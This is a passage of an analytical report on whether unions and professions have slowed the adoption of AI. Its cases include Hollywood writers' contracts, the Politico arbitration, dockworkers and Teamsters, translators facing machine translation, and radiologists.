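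The figure of 300 titles shows that the 2023 contracts did not keep generative AI out of Hollywood. It doesn't measure how much work AI did, because a title with one altered shot may count the same as one with hundreds.

Script writing looks different. In 2025 the guild's magazine, Written By, reported that the guild had met every major studio and had seen no evidence that they were using AI to write material or assigning writers to work on AI-generated scripts. The guild does not appear to have brought any public grievance over its AI terms either. This is what we would expect if the contract worked, but there are at least three other reasons why studios might have held back:

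- The models of 2023 to 2025 were poor at sustaining a story over the length of a film, so the capability gap was small or negative.
- American copyright law requires a human author. A studio that filmed a script written entirely by AI might be unable to stop others from copying the script.
- Scripts are a small part of the cost of most large productions. Under the 2026 contract, a complete rewrite of a high-budget screenplay costs at least $57,500, which is about 0.1% of the budget of a $50 million film. Leading writers earn many times the minimum, but effects and filming still offer far larger savings.

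The guild's evidence is also limited to what studios tell it and what members report. A writer who secretly used a chatbot would have little reason to report it, and an executive who uses AI to draft notes on a script may not count that as writing. The absence of AI scripts at the studios is therefore good evidence that they weren't openly replacing writers, but it reveals little about how much AI went into the scripts.

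The guild's public disputes have mostly concerned AI training. In December 2024 it wrote to the heads of seven companies urging them to stop AI developers from using scripts without permission. According to a statement reproduced by Screen Daily, studios hold certain rights in trust for writers and therefore have a duty to defend them. The guild has also filed briefs in copyright cases, including one in October 2026 that supports *The New York Times* against Microsoft and OpenAI. If courts required AI companies to pay for training data, that could affect the cost of AI more than any contract clause about screenwriting, but the change would come from copyright law and apply far beyond Hollywood.

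The clearest solidarity norm among the writers is outside the contract's AI terms. The guild tells members to refuse if a studio asks to use AI transcription in a pitch meeting, because a transcript would give the studio written material for free. Transcription software is cheap and works well, so the refusal can't be explained by the software offering little benefit. It is hard to tell how many writers comply, since the guild gives no figures and a writer who needs the job may be reluctant to refuse.

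Studios could avoid all these rules by making more films with non-union or foreign crews. According to IBC, two of the three AI-assisted titles that Netflix named came from India and Brazil. But the Brazilian series is about Brazil's 1970 World Cup team, so Netflix would probably have made it there anyway. Film production had also been leaving Los Angeles for places with tax incentives and cheaper labour long before 2023, so a fall in filming there wouldn't show that studios were escaping the AI terms.

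New formats are a more likely gap. The actors' 2026 contract leaves pay for very short vertical dramas, made for phones, open to negotiation. If a studio began making many of them, the union could ask for talks, and if those failed it could only publish recommendations. Producers also have most to gain from AI in cheap, quickly made programmes. A film company might find it easier to expand in a lightly regulated format than to fight over a feature film, just as the cotton makers of Normandy moved to guild-free enclaves.

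### Newsrooms and the Politico ruling

Journalists have taken a similar approach, and dozens of contracts negotiated by the NewsGuild, the main union for American journalists, now contain AI clauses. The Politico arbitration, mentioned earlier, is the best test so far of what such a clause can do. Politico's contract required the company to give notice and bargain only over AI tools that would materially change job duties or could lead to layoffs. It also required human oversight of any AI used in newsgathering.

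Both disputed products did work that resembled journalism. One posted live summaries of the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate near the top of Politico's home page. The other, Capitol AI Report-Builder, wrote 500-word reports for paying subscribers and cited articles by Politico's journalists. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), the arbitrator found that nobody had edited either product's output and that the reports contained "glaring errors". Politico's chief executive and global editor-in-chief said they respected the decision, Press Gazette reported.

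The journalists won about 15 months after they complained, and the agreement to shut the report builder came several months after that, so the clause removed both products after launch without delaying either one. If management had given notice, it would have had to wait 60 days but might have kept both products in some form. Other publishers will probably learn from this to give notice, in which case such a clause will usually delay each tool by about two months.

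Human oversight could remain costly even after accuracy improves, because an editor has to read each report. Paying the editor takes away much of the automated product's price advantage.

The ruling left Politico free to use AI in other ways. Many newsroom uses, such as transcribing interviews or searching documents, may not change anyone's duties enough to require notice. AI clauses are therefore likely to hold back the automatic publishing of news more than journalists' own use of AI.

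### Ports and driverless trucks

The dockworkers' contract on the US East and Gulf Coasts bans full automation, which makes it much stricter than any contract in film or journalism. The difference comes more from leverage than from hostility to technology. Shippers have few other ports nearby, and a strike can stop most of the coast's container trade within a day. During a strike, a studio can still release finished films and buy foreign series.

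A union's public statements about AI are a poor guide to how strict it will be. *How Major Labor Unions are Positioning on AI* (Mills Rodrigo, 2025) found that the East Coast dockworkers' union had said little about AI, while the West Coast union had condemned its use to "surveil, discipline, and displace workers". Yet fully autonomous cranes operate only on the West Coast.

Truck drivers face a harder problem, because a union's contract with one freight company doesn't stop a non-union start-up from running driverless trucks on the same road. The Teamsters, who represent 1.3 million workers in the US and Canada, have therefore sought laws. In California, the union and its allies twice got the legislature to pass a ban on self-driving trucks without a human aboard, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it both times. Colorado's governor vetoed a similar bill in 2025.

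These vetoes fit Comin and Hobijn's argument that a trade needs lawmakers who are in a position to help it. The Teamsters won majorities for their bills, but the governors vetoed them. Safety regulation was also keeping driverless trucks off California's roads. When Newsom issued his vetoes, the state's vehicle regulator did not allow heavy driverless trucks on public roads, and that restriction would have continued without the union.

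The Teamsters might still have some effect by lobbying on those regulations or by making companies expect a ban. A company choosing where to launch could reasonably prefer a state where no such bill had come close to passing. But weather, freight routes and existing law also affect that choice, so we probably can't isolate the union's effect with the evidence we have.

Peter Finn, a Teamsters vice president, told Mills Rodrigo that the union did not oppose technology that creates jobs, but would fight technology meant "simply to automate and eliminate labor costs". Trucking is a stronger test of resistance than office software because a driverless truck removes most of the driver's work at once. A chatbot usually takes over part of a job, and a union can more easily bargain over the part that remains.

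### Which clauses could delay AI?

The clauses in these contracts fall into five types, which affect adoption in different ways.

| Type | Examples | Likely effect on adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 60 days at Politico; notice to the writers' guild of training licences | A delay of weeks or months, or none if the use can proceed meanwhile |
| Consent | Actors' replicas and AI dubbing; writers' freedom to refuse AI | Depends on who can refuse and how easily the employer can replace them |
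| Pay | Full fee for a writer given an AI draft; minimum pay for some replicas | A slowdown where lower pay was the main attraction |
| Staffing | One added job per semi-automated crane; two writers kept on during production | A modest slowdown; preserves jobs |
| Prohibition | No fully automated port equipment; no replicas during a strike | A ceiling on the banned use while the contract lasts |

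Notice clauses are probably the easiest for unions to win, because they leave the final decision with the employer. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails* (2026) reports that the union representing Las Vegas casino workers won advance notice of new technology. Lawyers told the outlet that employers want contracts that protect their right to make decisions about AI, but would still have to notify the union and discuss the effects on staff. Even a contract that favors the employer may therefore delay adoption slightly.

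If a firm will use a tool for five years and bargaining delays its introduction by two months, the firm loses about 3% of the tool's useful life. If the firm bargains while it is still testing the tool, the clause may cause no delay. A notice period matters more if a union can treat every substantial upgrade as a new tool, since AI products change several times a year. At Politico the test was whether a tool materially affected job duties, so most upgrades would probably not need new notice.

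How much a consent clause limits employers depends on who can refuse. If an actor refuses, the role may just go to someone else, but the dockworkers' union has a collective veto over new equipment, subject to arbitration, which employers can't avoid by hiring a different dockworker. Individual consent should therefore have a large effect on the use of famous actors' likenesses and a small effect on the use of AI for minor roles. An exact forecast would require data on how many actors refuse, which the unions have not published.

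Pay clauses can slow the use of AI for longer than notice clauses because they remove part of the financial gain for as long as the contract lasts. They work poorly when employers want AI for reasons other than lower pay. The rule on AI drafts stops studios from saving money by paying a writer only a rewrite fee, but it doesn't deter a studio that wants scripts faster or wants to test ten versions of a plot before hiring anyone.

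Some of the most useful protection for writers doesn't mention AI. For many American and Canadian streaming series, the contract requires the company to employ at least two writers, besides the showrunner, for up to 20 weeks during production. The 2026 agreement extended this to more series. Even if software let one writer do the work of two, a studio would still have to employ the minimum. It could still adopt the software, though, so staffing rules should affect forecasts of jobs more than forecasts of AI use, as with the firemen on diesel locomotives.

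Bans have the largest effect on the AI uses they cover, but few unions win them. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, did not get a ban on synthetic actors, and the writers gave up theirs in 2023. The bans in the actors' contract are narrow, such as the one on using digital replicas for sexual or nude depictions of children. The AI protections that Hollywood unions won are mostly procedures and fees, which a forecaster could easily mistake for bans.

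Agreements elsewhere follow the same pattern. Partnership on AI's *These 3 Agreements Secured AI Protections for 30,000 Union Workers* describes deals involving Irish financial staff, Italian communication workers and public employees in Pennsylvania. The Italian case suggested that unions might not be able to stop AI tools but could help govern them. Partnership on AI, a non-profit founded by technology companies, favours cooperation and may have chosen cases that show it working. But the Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, which calls for stronger unions, also cites union gains that would not stop an employer from giving every employee a chatbot, such as limits on surveillance and protection against job displacement.

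Healthcare may be an exception. LRI Online reports that nurses at 17 American hospitals won a say in the introduction of AI in October 2024, and that nurses were still protesting over AI in July 2026. Hospitals have to consider patient safety and liability, which gives nurses arguments that screenwriters lack. But a say in decisions gives nurses much less power than a veto, and a protest does not show that a hospital delayed using AI.

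### Unions that gain from AI

Some unions are working to speed up AI. The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW) opposes any ban on building data centres, which house the computers that run AI, because its members help build them. In July 2025 its president called AI and the demand for energy part of a "historic opportunity" to grow the union, according to Mills Rodrigo.

Other unions want to pause data centre construction. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt it until Congress passed safeguards. Truthout's *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* reports that the largest nurses' union, a university professors' association and a flight attendants' union backed the bill. The building trades unions opposed it, and their president attended the groundbreaking of a 1.4-gigawatt data centre for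 Oracle and OpenAI in Michigan.

The split reflects what each union's members stand to gain or lose. Electricians get work from data centres whether or not the AI inside them later replaces office staff, while nurses get none of the construction jobs and expect to work alongside the AI. The AFL-CIO, a federation that includes many unions on both sides, has called for safeguards but opposes the pause. Parker's argument about unions of many occupations also applies to federations, which will rarely commit to stopping a technology when their member unions disagree.

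Union members also disagree among themselves. The American Federation of Teachers accepted $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic for an academy in New York that trains teachers to use AI. The union's president, Randi Weingarten, argues that teachers should be "in the driver's seat". Lois Weiner, a teachers' union activist, told Truthout that the leadership had made the decision without an informed debate among members, and that unions should contest the idea that AI is inevitable. The academy is likely to increase AI adoption in schools, whatever members think of it.

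Electricians may affect AI adoption across the whole economy more than writers do. A screenwriting rule affects a few thousand people in one industry, while data centres supply computing power to every industry that uses AI. If construction unions help to defeat a pause or win permits for sites that local residents oppose, they could bring forward far more AI use than the writers' contract prevents. The size of this effect is unknown because many of these projects would have gone ahead without union support. Even so, a forecast that counted only the unions resisting AI would overestimate how much organised labour slows its adoption.

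## Did translators slow machine translation?

Translators have faced automation for longer than almost any other profession, and few have a union contract like the Hollywood writers'. Machine translation has been free online since 1997. Translators have campaigned against publishers that use it and turned down work on the terms agencies offer. These efforts seem to have slowed its adoption very little in commercial translation and perhaps somewhat in literary publishing.

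Machine translation took a long time to spread, mainly because its output was poor. The Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey recounts in *AI and the Need for Translations and Foreign Language Skills* that researchers tried it on an IBM computer in 1954, but a 1966 American report questioned whether it was feasible and research funding fell. Google launched its translation service in 2006 and a mobile app in 2010. Neural networks improved the results from about 2016, and chatbots that could translate followed in 2022.

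### How post-editing works

Most commercial translators are freelancers who get much of their work from agencies. The agency sells a translation to a company and pays the translator by the word or, for subtitles, by the minute of video. In post-editing, the agency machine-translates the text and pays the translator a lower rate to correct the result.

Pay cuts can be large. Petr Čermoch, who translates television subtitles into Czech, told the Financial Times (*How AI has de-skilled translation*) that one big agency offered $5 per minute of video before it switched to post-editing and $1.50 afterwards. To earn the same per hour, he would have to work more than three times as fast. A translator of legal and financial texts said agencies in her field had cut their rates per word by about half. Careful checking is slow because the translator has to read the original and the machine's version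 side by side. One translator in Taiwan called it "two or three times harder" than translating.

Machine translation can raise or lower a translator's hourly pay, depending on who runs the software. Suppose a translator charges $100 for a text that takes four hours, or $25 an hour, and machine translation cuts the job to three hours. If the agency runs the software and pays $50, the translator earns about $17 an hour. If the translator runs it privately and still charges $100, the rate rises to about $33.

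The *European Language Industry Survey 2025* (ELIS Research, 2025) found that the share of freelancers who used machine translation on their own initiative rose from 58% to 69% in a year, while the share of projects that clients had already machine-translated stayed at 24%. Translators have therefore objected more to the discount clients expect for machine-translated work than to the tool.

### What translators did

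Translators have resisted post-editing mostly by turning down work individually. Many experienced translators told the Financial Times that they refused it. Others accept it but press for better rates. In a 2025 survey by the agency GTS Translation, many freelancers resisted giving a discount for post-editing, and those who gave one mostly took 10–30% off. Agencies in the Financial Times's examples cut rates by 50–70%, so some of GTS's respondents may have reported the rates they ask for rather than the rates they are paid.

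Professional associations have mostly tried to influence how other people use the technology. A 2025 position paper from the International Federation of Translators, summarised in *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI* (2026), raised copyright questions about training on public content and called for transparency about data. Britain's Chartered Institute of Linguists (CIOL) does not seem to enforce a norm against using AI. It encourages its members to adapt, and in a conference presentation, *The Landscape for Linguists in 2026* (2026), its leaders also asked members to respect translators who prefer not to use AI.

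Literary translators have been more openly opposed. The French literary translators' association (ATLF) has 867 members. Its *Rapport activites 2025* (2026) lists protests it joined in Paris and Montpellier on 30 September 2025, the feast day of St Jerome, the patron saint of translators.

Its main target since then has been Harlequin, the romance publisher. On 15 December 2025 the association and the collective En chair et en os ("in flesh and bone") accused Harlequin's French division of dropping its translators and sending their work to Fluent Planet, an agency in Bordeaux. Their open appeal, ATLF's *Bradage de la traduction, plan social invisible* (2025), urged book workers, publishers and readers to keep machine translation out of publishing houses. The two groups said Fluent Planet would machine-translate the novels and then have people check them, according to 404 Media's *HarperCollins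 Will Use AI to Translate Harlequin Romance Novels*.

HarperCollins France, which owns the division, replied that it was "conducting tests" with the agency. In its statement in Publishers Weekly's *Harlequin France to Test AI Translation* (2026), the company said that Fluent Planet used experienced translators and that it had not relied on machine translation alone for any Harlequin collection, but it did not offer to stop. A New York Times report from February 2026, quoted in Language Hat's *Two Translation Stories*, described the industry's reaction as "both outrage and resignation".

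The Dutch publisher Veen Bosch & Keuning conceded more. It announced in 2024 that it would use AI to translate commercial fiction, but after translators and authors objected, it said it would do so only with the author's permission, according to Latin American Literature Today's *Are Translators Necessary?* (2025). Like Hollywood's dubbing rule, this gives no say to the person who would lose the work, here the translator.

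Campaigns against publishers also can't reach authors who publish their own books. In November 2025 Amazon began offering some of these authors machine translation of their e-books.

### What happened to adoption, pay and jobs

Adoption of machine translation has been fast. European agencies told ELIS Research that they used it in 50% of their projects, ten percentage points more than a year earlier, and freelancers reported using it in 54% of theirs. The share of freelancers who chose to use it in at least half of their projects rose from 16% to 29%. The survey covered 654 freelancers and 179 companies, mostly small European ones, and the sample changes from year to year, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain. Still, usage would not be this high if translators had an effective norm against the technology.

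The strongest study of translator jobs is by Llanos-Paredes and Frey (2025), who compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after Google released its translation app in 2010. Translator employment grew more slowly where people used the app more, as would be expected if machine translation replaces translators. They estimate that each percentage-point increase in use lowered employment growth by about 0.7 percentage points. Frey writes that about 28,000 fewer translator jobs emerged between 2010 and 2023 than might otherwise have been expected.

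Heavy use of the app might reflect something else that affects translators, such as a change in immigration. To account for this, Llanos-Paredes and Frey used an instrumental variable, a factor that changes how much people use the app but should not affect translators in any other way. They also ran placebo tests, which look for the same pattern where machine translation should have had no effect. Both methods supported the result.

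The 28,000 are mostly jobs that were never created, not dismissals. They date largely from years when machine translation was much worse than it is now, so a technology can reduce demand for professionals well before it matches their work. Translators could do little about this, because anyone could use a free app without involving them. Employers in places that used machine translation heavily also advertised fewer jobs that required Spanish, Chinese, German, French or Japanese. Many of those jobs were in fields such as customer service, where no translators' association could have objected.

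The figures for recent years are inconsistent. The official figures for 2025 come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Interpreters and Translators*, and those for 2023 come from an earlier bureau estimate reported by the trade publication Slator.

| US measure | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| All translator and interpreter jobs | 2023–25 | 78,300 to 73,900, down 6% |
| Self-employed only | 2023–25 | About 25,100 to 20,700, down 17% |
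| Employees only | 2023–25 | About 53,200 in both years |
| Share of all employment, employees only (Financial Times) | Since its peak | Down almost 20% |

The middle two rows follow from the bureau's totals and the self-employed share of workers, which fell from 32% to 28%. Those shares are rounded, so the split is approximate, but it suggests freelancers accounted for nearly all of the recent loss. The Financial Times looked at a longer period and at translators' share of employment, which falls whenever other occupations grow faster. This may explain part of the gap between its figure and the flat number of employees.

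Online freelancers fared much worse. New translation projects on major online marketplaces fell almost 50% in the two years after ChatGPT's release, according to an Oxford Internet Institute index that the Financial Times cites. Official statistics probably miss much of this decline, since many online freelancers live outside the United States or translate part-time.

Sources also disagree about pay. The Financial Times reports that typical wages for American translators are now consistently below the economy-wide average. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts their median pay at $60,170 in May 2025, compared with $50,980 for all occupations. Both could be right, because high earners pull the average for all workers well above the median. The bureau's wage data also leave out the self-employed and include court and hospital interpreters, whose work machines have affected less.

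The bureau expects 2% more jobs by 2035, partly because it believes computers can't yet match human translators in most cases. That would reverse the recent decline, and the forecast looks optimistic given how much translation software has improved.

Surveys are mixed on whether translators will stay in the profession. Nearly a quarter of freelancers in the European survey were considering giving up freelance work. *Translators' work-related quality of life survey report 2025* (2025) found that 66% of respondents in Britain expected to remain in the profession for at least five years. These surveys reach few people who have already left, so they probably understate the losses.

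### Why refusal had little effect

Agencies could usually replace a translator who refused. The agencies in the European survey send about 60% of their business to outside suppliers, including freelancers, whom they can stop using without a dismissal. The French association called Harlequin's plan an invisible "plan social", the French term for a collective redundancy scheme. Employers in France generally have to follow a set legal procedure when they dismiss ten or more staff within a month, but not when they stop using freelancers.

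Translators' refusal to post-edit seems to have changed who did the work more than whether it was done. The Financial Times reports that as experienced translators left, less skilled people replaced them. More companies are also dropping the human check because they are satisfied with the machine's output. Quality may have suffered, but that slows adoption only if customers notice and care.

Many customers can't tell whether a translation was done by machine, and a company where nobody reads the target language can't even judge its quality. Other translators can't easily tell either, so a colleague who secretly uses a machine runs little risk of disapproval. In the model of peer pressure described earlier, a norm collapses when the chance of detection is this low.

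Translators had also supplied much of the material used to train machine translation. Since the 1990s, many have worked with translation memories, databases that store each sentence beside its translation for reuse. *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI* explains that these databases turned translators' judgements into training data. A translator who stops work today can't withdraw sentences that agencies and developers already hold. Like the Writers Guild, the American Literary Translators Association (ALTA) has turned to the courts over training data, co-filing a brief in a copyright case that involves OpenAI.

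Licensing offers little protection, because in most places anyone may sell a translation. The Canadian province of Quebec has a professional order with about 2,750 members, but the law reserves only the title of certified translator, not the work. Bowker and Rodrigues surveyed the order's members in late 2025 for *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI* (2026). Respondents commonly reported losing work and having clients insist on AI, and most saw their work shifting towards post-editing. Of the 197 who answered a question about leaving because of AI, 29% were thinking of it.

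When asked how they were trying to sustain their careers, survey respondents most often chose specialisation and further training, and much less often working with other translators. Only 175 people completed the survey, so it may not represent the whole order. Still, 44% of respondents had mixed feelings about AI and over a quarter felt positive, which is a weak basis for collective refusal.

Competition law also makes collective refusal risky. It treats freelancers as separate businesses, so an agreement among them not to work below a certain rate can count as price-fixing. In 1990 the US Supreme Court ruled against private lawyers who had jointly stopped taking court-appointed cases until the city of Washington raised their fees. A joint refusal to post-edit for less than an agreed rate would look much the same. In 1997 the Federal Trade Commission found that minimum rates set by an international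 association of conference interpreters were illegal.

European law has become more permissive. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about substitute orchestra musicians, that a collective agreement could not set minimum fees for genuinely self-employed workers. The European Commission's 2022 guidelines allow people who work alone to bargain collectively if, for example, they earn at least half of their income from one client. The Commission also said it would not act against collective agreements between people who work alone and larger firms. But the guidelines don't oblige an agency to negotiate, and they don't let translators fix prices among themselves.

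Translators' associations have found partial substitutes for telling members what to charge. The Belgian association, CBTI-BKVT, for instance, surveyed what freelancers charge for translation, revision and post-editing and published the results in its *Rates survey 2025* (2025).

Competition law is probably not the main reason resistance failed. Without it, translators would still have to organise people scattered across many countries, and agencies could hire those who didn't join, or rely on machine translation alone. The law matters more in markets where a small group of translators does most of the work, since they could otherwise agree on terms fairly easily.

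### Where people kept the work

Solidarity most plausibly made a difference in literary publishing. Translators of novels have a public profile, authors often take their side, and publishers that depend on their reputation risk damaging it. But quality also matters. The Publisher's *Readers can't spot AI translations but still prefer humans* (2026) reports that readers can't reliably identify AI literary translations, yet prefer human ones two times out of three. If readers prefer a text without knowing who translated it, the preference can't come from loyalty to translators.

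Cost also affects how quickly publishers adopt AI. The first publishers to use machine translation chose romances and commercial fiction, where books are cheap and the translator's fee is a large part of the cost of a foreign edition. Grants partly fund much other literary translation in Europe. If a grant covers most of the fee, the publisher saves little by using a machine. Snaije (2026), in *Frankfurter Buchmesse 2026*, describes European support for translators as wholehearted for the moment but tenuous because of AI. Solidarity has therefore probably delayed AI at publishers that care about their reputation, but Harlequin's tests suggest it has much less effect where price matters most.

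In Germany, France, Spain and many other countries, courts and public offices generally accept a foreign birth certificate or judgment only with a translation signed by an officially appointed, or sworn, translator. These rules exist so that someone is answerable for errors, and they would apply even if every translator welcomed AI. They protect sworn translators' jobs but do not necessarily slow the technology, because a translator can often draft with a machine, check the result and sign it. Radiologists are a better test of what such rules can do, because their profession controls far more of its work through licensing.

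The law also creates demand for translation at public institutions. EU legislation has to appear in 24 official languages, and The Irish Times' *'The focus is finding people from Ireland'* (2026) reported in October that the EU was looking for new English translators. This recruitment shows that the institutions still want human translators, but Brexit had made native English speakers with EU citizenship scarcer, so the hiring doesn't show that translators kept machines out.

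Interpreting, the translation of speech, has held up better than written translation for legal and quality reasons. Most American states require certification for court interpreters. In healthcare, a federal rule issued in 2024 required providers that receive federal money to have a qualified person review machine translations of critical texts. Interpreters must also cope with interruptions, accents and frightened patients, and people can lose their liberty or health because of an error. Solidarity is a poor explanation, because travellers use translation apps in shops and hotels, where no such law applies and mistakes matter less.

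Interpreters' advantage in quality may not protect them for long. CIOL told its members at a 2026 conference that AI was still a long way from being reliable for interpreting in high-stakes settings. It also acknowledged that AI had improved much faster than expected, and that CIOL's long-standing message about AI's poor performance in non-European languages was probably no longer accurate for a growing number of them. If speech translation improved as quickly, the rules on court interpreting would still protect court interpreters, but not interpreters at business meetings.

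## Is professional resistance the reason radiologists still read scans?

Radiologists are doctors who interpret X-rays and other medical images. Unlike most translators, they need a licence and have strong professional bodies, so radiology is a good place to look for a profession that has held AI back. The best-known failed forecast about AI and jobs was also about radiology.

### Hinton's forecast

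At a conference in Toronto in 2016, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists. He called it "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, or ten at most. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the United States has about 10% more active radiologists than in 2016, and that their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. Employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs in May 2026, and 1,470 of them had been open for more than 60 days.

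Hospitals have had plenty of AI software to choose from. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices, listed more than 1,300 AI-enabled devices across all specialties in December 2025, according to Radiology Business (2025). Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, counts at least 255 radiology devices that the agency cleared in 2025 alone. Use is harder to measure, but in a 2020 survey by the American College of Radiology (ACR), the main professional body for US radiologists, about 30% of respondents used AI in their practice. The share is probably much higher now.

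In May 2025 Hinton said that he had meant his forecast to cover only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. In a June 2026 interview, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), he called the forecast "a bad prediction". He said that cheaper reading had led to more scans and that he had misunderstood the job, partly because he had based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who only interpreted scans. He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually.

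Hinton's advice may have done some harm. A young doctor writing in The New Republic knew at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience in 2016, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. The distinction matters because AI could have become better at reading scans without making radiologists unnecessary. We therefore need to explain both why hospitals still want so many radiologists and why radiologists, not software, still read the scans.

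### Why hospitals still want radiologists

Radiology caseloads rose 25% between 2018 and early 2025, according to figures that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites. If AI had let each radiologist read 20% more scans over the same period, hospitals would still have needed about 4% more radiologists. Hinton thinks AI adds to demand by making scans cheaper to interpret, but it is unclear how much of the growth this explains, because an ageing population and wider health insurance would have raised demand anyway.

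Radiologists also do much besides reading scans. They advise other doctors, and some perform procedures on patients. A 2013 study found that radiologists at hospitals in Vancouver spent a little over a third of their time interpreting images. If AI did all of that work and nothing else changed, hospitals would need about a third fewer radiologists. Christoph Herpfer, an economist quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, expects radiologists to spend more time on their other tasks instead.

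Neither rising demand nor radiologists' other duties can explain why they still read scans. Radiologists are in short supply and earn more than half a million dollars a year on average, which gives hospitals more reason to hand the work to software. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model of automation, employers would try to automate such highly paid work first.

### What the software can do

For most kinds of scan, the software has not been good enough to work alone. A typical product looks for one problem, such as bleeding in the brain, while a radiologist has to notice anything wrong. *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* (Reuter, 2026) describes a tool that would draft preliminary reports covering more than 100 findings, but the company was still developing it in June 2026. Reading a scan also takes information that isn't in the image, such as the patient's history, which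 a radiologist may get from the chart or the patient's doctor (*Premature Autopsy*, The Pennsylvania Gazette).

Narrow tools can even slow radiologists down. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says radiologists can lose time working out which of a detection tool's alerts are false. If a tool flags 100 scans out of 1,000 and only 20 have a real problem, a radiologist must investigate and dismiss the other 80. Langlotz also told Knowable Magazine that even software more reliable on average than a skilled radiologist will make some mistakes that a human would not.

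But the capability gap is changing quickly. In September 2026, the Chinese outlet 新智元 described a system reported in the journal *Science* as the first expert-level AI for general medical imaging (*Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了*).

The evidence is strongest for breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk. Two radiologists read those with the highest scores and one read the rest. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and AI did not increase false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, a difference that could be due to chance. In interim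 results, AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

American hospitals can't expect the same reduction in readings, because they normally have only one radiologist read each mammogram. The Swedish trial mostly replaced the second reader. To reduce the number of readings, an American hospital would have to replace the only reader, which the trial did not test.

### Do radiologists reject good advice?

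Radiologists underuse AI's advice, at least in experiments. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), 180 radiologists assessed chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's predictions and sometimes with the patient's history. The patient's history improved their accuracy on average, but the AI's predictions did not, even though the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own judgement, and they treated its prediction as independent evidence although it was based on the same image they were reading.

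Solidarity is a poor explanation for these mistakes. The radiologists' jobs did not depend on the experiment, and misjudging how much two opinions overlap does not protect their profession. Overconfidence is a better explanation, and some doctors may also fear that relying on AI will make them look less competent.

Other radiologists trust AI too much. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced classified about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Even among the most experienced, accuracy fell from about 82% to 45%. Radiologists with a strong norm against AI would not have deferred to it so readily.

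### Payment and liability

American radiologists quickly adopted an earlier tool once they could charge for it. Computer-aided detection (CAD) marks suspicious areas on a mammogram for the radiologist to check. The FDA approved the first system in 1998, and Medicare, the government health insurer for older Americans, raised its payment for CAD in 2002. By 2008 radiologists were using CAD on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. Lehman and colleagues (2015) later compared about 626,000 mammograms and found that CAD had not made radiologists more accurate. Radiologists detected 85.3% of cancers with CAD and 87.3% without it.

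The spread of CAD shows that radiologists had no general objection to computers, but it doesn't show how they would react to software that works alone. CAD threatened nobody's job, because it brought in an extra fee and left the radiologist in charge.

Practices earn no extra fee for using most current AI tools. The American College of Radiology (2026) told the FDA that practices receive no dedicated payment for checking that AI works properly. The college has also called payment policy "unsustainable" and one of the biggest barriers to private AI innovation, according to Radiology Business' *American College of Radiology urges HHS to address 'unsustainable' AI payment policy*. Radiologists would benefit from higher fees, which is a reason to be wary of this argument, but the history of computer-aided detection (CAD) supports it.

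For software that works alone, the payment rules are a much bigger obstacle than professional resistance. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that Medicare and Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. A hospital that let AI make the final reading would save the radiologist's time but lose the payment.

Liability gives hospitals another reason to keep a radiologist. A radiologist who signs a report takes responsibility for it, but it is unclear who would answer for a diagnosis that an AI missed. A company can solve this problem by accepting liability for its product's errors, as the maker of IDx-DR did. The FDA authorised IDx-DR in 2018 to check photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a specialist reading them, and Medicare later agreed to pay for the test. Eye specialists still do most of this screening,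 so authorisation, payment and the maker's acceptance of liability did not lead to rapid adoption.

### Why American scans did not go to India

The best evidence on licensing comes from an earlier threat to radiologists' jobs. By the early 2000s, hospitals could send digital scans anywhere in the world, and American newspapers reported that doctors in India would soon read them for much less money. In *Offshoring and Radiology* (2005), the economist Frank Levy and his colleague Ari Goelman found that very few radiologists in India were reading American scans.

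The rules explain most of this. A doctor generally needed American specialist training, a licence from the patient's state and malpractice insurance to read scans for an American hospital. Medicare did not pay for readings made abroad. Many of the doctors who read American scans from overseas had trained in the United States and moved to places such as Australia. They gave preliminary reports during the American night, and a radiologist in the United States made the final reading in the morning.

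Kyoung-Hee Yu and Levy later compared the United States with Britain and Singapore, where health services were more willing to have scans read abroad and the profession had less control over such decisions. This suggests that American rules, rather than difficulty reading scans remotely, kept the work in the United States.

The Indian radiologists were cheaper and had no obvious gap in ability, so their case is a cleaner test of licensing than AI has been so far. The rules that kept them out would also keep out software that matched a good radiologist. But we can't attribute the whole effect to solidarity, because the rules also let patients and courts hold a doctor to a known standard of training, and most of the rules existed long before anyone could send a scan abroad.

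### What the professional bodies want

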